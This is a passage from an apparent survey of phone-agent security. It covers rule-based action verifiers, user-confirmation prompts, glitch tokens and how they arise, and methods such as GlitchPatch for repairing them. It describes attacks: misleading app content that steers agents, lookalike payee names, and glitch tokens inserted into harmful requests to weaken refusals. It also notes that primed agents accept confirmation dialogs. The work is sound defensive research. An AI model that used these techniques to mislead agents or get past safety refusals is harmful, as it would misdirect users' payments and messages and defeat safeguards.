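If a rule leaves out a condition, the verifier will allow actions that violate the request. If a rule includes a condition the user never asked for, the agent may be unable to finish the task, because it can't override a block on a critical action. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this second risk but didn't see it in their tests. They also tried writing the rules several times and taking a majority vote, which took more computation but raised accuracy on the hardest cases to 96% without the memory and 100% with it.

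Their restaurant example shows how easily a rule can be slightly wrong. The third rule ends the task when the selected time is before 7 PM and no table is available. If the agent tries 6 PM and finds it full, the rule counts the task as finished, even though there may be a table at 5:30. The user could miss a dinner reservation because of this mistake, and a similar one in a banking app could let a payment through.

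Text comparison is another weak point. Users don't always write names and dates exactly as the app does, so the verifier treats two pieces of text as matching if a model rates their meanings as similar enough. This is sensible for "Jan 01" and "January 1st", but an attacker could choose an account name close to the intended recipient's. The verifier should require payee names, account numbers and web addresses to match exactly, or to match an entry the user has already approved.

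Even correct rules can fail if the app reports misleading information. In an app that reports its data accurately, the recipient of a message comes from the app's own data, which text in a note can't change. But outsiders supply other values, such as product names. If a rule requires a product with a certain name, a dishonest seller can satisfy it by giving a different product that name.

A hostile developer can defeat the verifier completely, because the library runs inside the app. For example, the app could report a payment to John but send the money to someone else. For apps without the library, an agent could try to read the same information from the screen, but then falsified screenshots could mislead both the agent and the verifier. The verifier therefore protects best against misleading content in an app with a trustworthy developer, the situation *Hijacking JARVIS* studied, and does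 little about decoys that a hostile developer has built in.

### Asking the user

*Hijacking JARVIS* recommends that agents get the user's explicit consent before they delete data or do anything else that could be destructive. Asking would have saved the recipes, and would also protect the packing list if the user read the question carefully.

The question has to reach the user and not the agent, since agents often accept a confirmation dialog when an earlier screen has prepared them to. It also has to be rare, or people will stop reading it. The rules can help keep it rare, because the agent needs to ask only about sensitive actions that no rule permits.

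The question's wording matters as much as its timing. If the model writes the question, it may repeat the attacker's claim that the agent is removing an outdated copy. A fixed program should instead show the original request next to the tap's actual effect. In this case, it would show that the user asked to add "passport" and that the next tap will delete the whole list for everyone who shares it.

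## Glitch tokens

A phone agent can go wrong even when nobody has tampered with the screen, because its model may misread a word in the user's request. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a model about "fort awesome", and it described an icon library. When they removed the space, it described a game about building forts, so "fortawesome" is a glitch token for that model. If a chat or an app had that name, an agent could tap a genuine button and still do the wrong thing.

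### Why some tokens fail

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or symbols. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). To build a vocabulary, BPE starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges a pair that often occurs together in a sample of text, adding each merged pair as a new token. To split a new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

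The model stores a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and adjusts it during training. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller sample of text, as Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp*. A string can be common in that sample and almost absent from the text that trains the model. Its input embedding then stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero, so the model learns almost nothing about what the token means and may misread it. Because the token is almost never the right answer in training, the model also learns to give it a very low probability in its output, and so may fail to repeat it.

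BPE also keeps the fragments it merges into longer tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome" because BPE created it as an intermediate step in building the token for the username "TheNitromeFan". When the full name appears in a text, the tokenizer uses the longer token, so the fragment rarely appears in the model's input.

A list of glitch tokens for one model is a poor guide to another, even when the two share a tokenizer, because the training text also matters. The GPT-NeoX tokenizer comes from the same dataset that trained GPT-NeoX 20B, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 of that model's 993 most suspicious tokens as under-trained. They confirmed 178 of 993 for OLMo v1.7, which uses the same tokenizer.

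### From discovery to taxonomy

Rumbelow and Watkins discovered glitch tokens in GPT models in 2023, as Fan, Li and Li (2026) recount in *GlitchCleaner*. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

A year later, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, searched the vocabularies of seven models. They asked each model to repeat a token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. They found 7,895 and sorted them into five types:

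- joined words, such as "ByPrimaryKey"
- strings of letters that don't form a word
- strings of symbols
- mixtures of letters and symbols
- strings with characters outside the basic English set, such as "réalis"

The models misspelled these tokens, refused the task, gave unrelated answers, repeated the question or produced random characters. Their answers were also longer, averaging 199 tokens for glitch tokens and 59 for normal ones. If the same happened in a phone agent, more time would pass between observing the screen and acting on it.

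### How common they are now

Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry in ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of each vocabulary failed at least one of three tasks. Some of those failures only show that models are bad at counting characters. If we count only tokens that the model couldn't repeat, the range falls to 6.8% to 9.6%.

Land and Bartolo's figure was much lower, typically 0.1% to 1%, but they used a stricter definition. They tested only the most suspicious 2% of tokens, left out fragments of characters, and counted a token only if the model gave it a probability below 1% when it was the correct output. Tang and colleagues' figure includes many tokens that the model handles unreliably, so Land and Bartolo's is a better estimate of how many it has barely learned.

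More training seems to reduce the number of glitch tokens. Fan and colleagues found 2,539 in one version of Mistral 7B and 1,020 in a later one. But even very large models have some. When Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has 685 billion parameters, to repeat "Azalera", it answered "saysay". *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (Willison, 2025) mentions a token, " Nameeee", that was sometimes mistaken for emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression.

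The evidence on the newest closed models is weaker. Tang and colleagues say the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they rely on user reports. The Opus report, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, concerns the phrase "see the below" followed by a dash. These are ordinary words, and the post suggests that Claude was continuing what looked like an unfinished prompt.

Most glitch tokens in ordinary text do little harm. Tang and colleagues found glitch tokens in 1.9% of the questions across four standard benchmarks. Their repair changed the input for 489 questions, but only seven answers changed between correct and incorrect. Models did much worse when the task depended on the string itself, correctly copying a sentence containing a glitch token only 39.5% of the time. A phone agent also depends on the string itself when it has to find a contact or type a message.

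### Ten tokens in ordinary phone tasks

For the AgentScan test, Wu and colleagues put ten of Li and colleagues' tokens into ordinary user instructions. The tokens disrupted AppAgent in four of ten trials, AutoDroid in three, Mobile-Agent-v2 and DroidBot-GPT in two each, and Mobile-Agent in one. They had no reported effect on the four commercial agents.

The open frameworks had 12 disruptions in 50 trials, or 24%. The difference between one disruption in ten trials and four in ten could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.30, Fisher's exact test).

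The tokens may not have caused all 12 disruptions, because any failed task counted as a disruption and there were no matching runs without the tokens. Phone agents fail so many ordinary tasks that a 24% failure rate would not be surprising without the tokens, and neither would the drop from two disruptions to none in the protected Mobile-Agent-v2.

The choice of tokens adds to the doubt because Li and colleagues had tested them on older models, including GPT-4, but not on GPT-4o, which all five frameworks used. Wu and colleagues don't say whether they checked that GPT-4o also mishandled these tokens, so some of the ten may have had no effect on it.

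Even if the tokens caused every failure, the test wouldn't show that an attacker can steer an agent. To do that, an attacker would need a token that the model misreads in a predictable and useful way, and would have to get it into the user's instruction. The hostile app in Wu and colleagues' threat model can't write that instruction, though a user could paste in such a token by accident.

### Could the tokens come from the screen?

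No one appears to have published a test of glitch tokens in the text on a phone agent's screen. Wu and colleagues used plain phrases in their display-injection test. Land and Bartolo warn that robustness to glitch tokens matters more as agents retrieve and process outside data.

The risk probably depends on how the agent reads the screen. If it gives the model text from the view tree or from text recognition, a product name or message goes through the tokenizer just as the user's request does. A screenshot doesn't go through the tokenizer, so a string in it would probably not reach the model as a glitch token. The problem could still occur when the model has to write the string, for instance to type it into a search field.

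An attacker might also use glitch tokens to weaken a model's refusals. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests per model and got unsafe answers to 23.4%. After their repair, this fell to 6.1%. In an earlier paper, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (2026), Tang, Qi and other colleagues reported an average unsafe rate of 96.36% before a different repair and 2.87% after it. The large gap between the rates before repair suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of tokens and requests. Both papers measured the models' answers rather than a phone agent's actions.

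### What the screen checks can catch

Suppose a user has a work chat called "fortawesome" and another called "Fort games", and asks the agent to send meeting notes to "fortawesome". If the model misreads the name and looks for "Fort builders", element binding finds no node with that name and the agent stops.

But if the model chooses "Fort games", binding and screen validation both accept the tap, because that chat is a real node in the right app, nothing covers it, and the screen hasn't changed. The notes then go to the wrong people.

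An ordinary program could catch this mistake by comparing the chosen chat's name with the request, character by character. "Fort games" doesn't appear in the request, so the agent would have to ask the user. The program doesn't use the model's tokens, so it can't misread the name in the same way. If a model first translates the request into rules, as in Lee and colleagues' verifier, the misreading could end up in the rules. An exact comparison would cause some needless questions, since people often write "Mum" for a contact saved under her full name.

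The agent can also restate the request and ask the user to confirm it. The program should again show the name of the chat it is about to open, taken directly from the node, because a model could repeat "fortawesome" correctly and still choose the wrong chat. Nobody seems to have measured how many glitch-token errors this confirmation would catch.

### Scanning a vocabulary

The simplest way to find glitch tokens is to ask the model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, but Li and colleagues say this typically takes over a week. They noticed that glitch tokens have similar embeddings and built GlitchHunter, a tool that searches for clusters of them. It cut the time by about 80% but missed more than a third of the glitch tokens on average (63.2% recall).

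Land and Bartolo use the embeddings to decide which tokens to test. One of their measures compares each token's output embedding, Eᵢ, with u, the average embedding of tokens known to be unused:

distance(i) = 1 − (Eᵢ · u) / (‖Eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

A small distance means that the token resembles the unused ones. For models with separate input and output embeddings, the indicator is an unusually small input embedding instead. On OLMo, prompting the model with all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained. Prompting it with only the 993 most suspicious tokens confirmed 175 of these, or 92%, with 2% of the prompts. Prompting is still necessary because other factors also affect the size of an embedding, as a comment on *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* points out.

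These shortcuts need access to the model's weights. A developer whose agent runs on a closed model could instead test only the contact and app names, by prompting the model to repeat each one and having a program compare the output with the original. This test would miss names that the model can repeat but not interpret correctly.

### Splitting the text differently

If developers used a list of glitch tokens to reject requests, they would block users who had done nothing wrong. If they instead deleted any text containing a glitch token, they could remove a name from a request, which would be worse than leaving it in.

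A better option is to keep the text and split it into other tokens. Deleting the merge rule that creates each glitch token does this, but it increased the total number of glitch tokens when Tang and colleagues tried it on two models. It fixed 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal ones. For example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also stopped the tokenizer from building "Infrastructure".

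Their own method, GlitchPatch, leaves the tokenizer alone and replaces only the glitch token, using a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text. It scores each possible replacement on 12 test prompts:

U = (fixed / 12) − 2 × (broken / passed before) − 0.02 × (added tokens / 8)

Suppose the model passed four of twelve prompts with the original token. A replacement fixes seven of the eight failures, breaks one of the four passes and adds two tokens. Its score is 0.583 − 0.5 − 0.005 ≈ 0.08, just above the minimum of 0.05. If it broke two passes, the score would be negative. GlitchPatch uses a replacement only if it also passes three basic checks and then four further prompts.

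Replacing glitch tokens with alternatives from a list fixed 85.1% of them on average. The method never replaces a normal token that appears by itself, so it can't break one. Some glitch tokens have no usable alternative, including 5% of those in Qwen3.8-27B. The list works for only one version of a model, so developers have to rebuild it after every update. They also need control over the tokens that reach the model, which agent developers who send text to a hosted model usually don't have.

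### Repairing the model

The other methods change what happens inside the model. *GlitchProber* (2024) corrects unusual internal activity while the model runs. GlitchEdit, from *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of normal tokens nearby. Fan and colleagues' GlitchCleaner trains a small add-on that switches on only when the input contains a glitch token. Tang and colleagues compared all three with GlitchPatch on ten models:

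| Method | Glitch tokens fixed | Average preparation time on eight A100 processors | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.6% | 2.2 hours | About 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.4% | 4.3 hours | None |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.7% | 10.4 hours | About 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.1% | 0.9 hours | Under 0.1% |

The last figure assumes that one request in ten contains a replaceable glitch token. For those requests alone, GlitchPatch added at most 0.71% on the three models where Tang and colleagues measured it.

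Fan and colleagues reported a higher repair rate of 86.9% for GlitchCleaner on older models. However, they trained the add-on with the same tokens and kind of prompt they used to find the glitch tokens, so the model may have partly memorized the answers. In their tests, ordinary retraining of the whole model on glitch tokens lowered its average score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 31.4% to 25.5%, while GlitchCleaner lowered it only to 31.0%.

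A repaired token isn't necessarily safe to rely on. In Tang and colleagues' tests of copying, answering questions and completing code, GlitchPatch raised average accuracy on inputs with glitch tokens from 45.2% to 67.8%. The model still got about a third of these tasks wrong, so an agent sending money to a named person would need to check the name.
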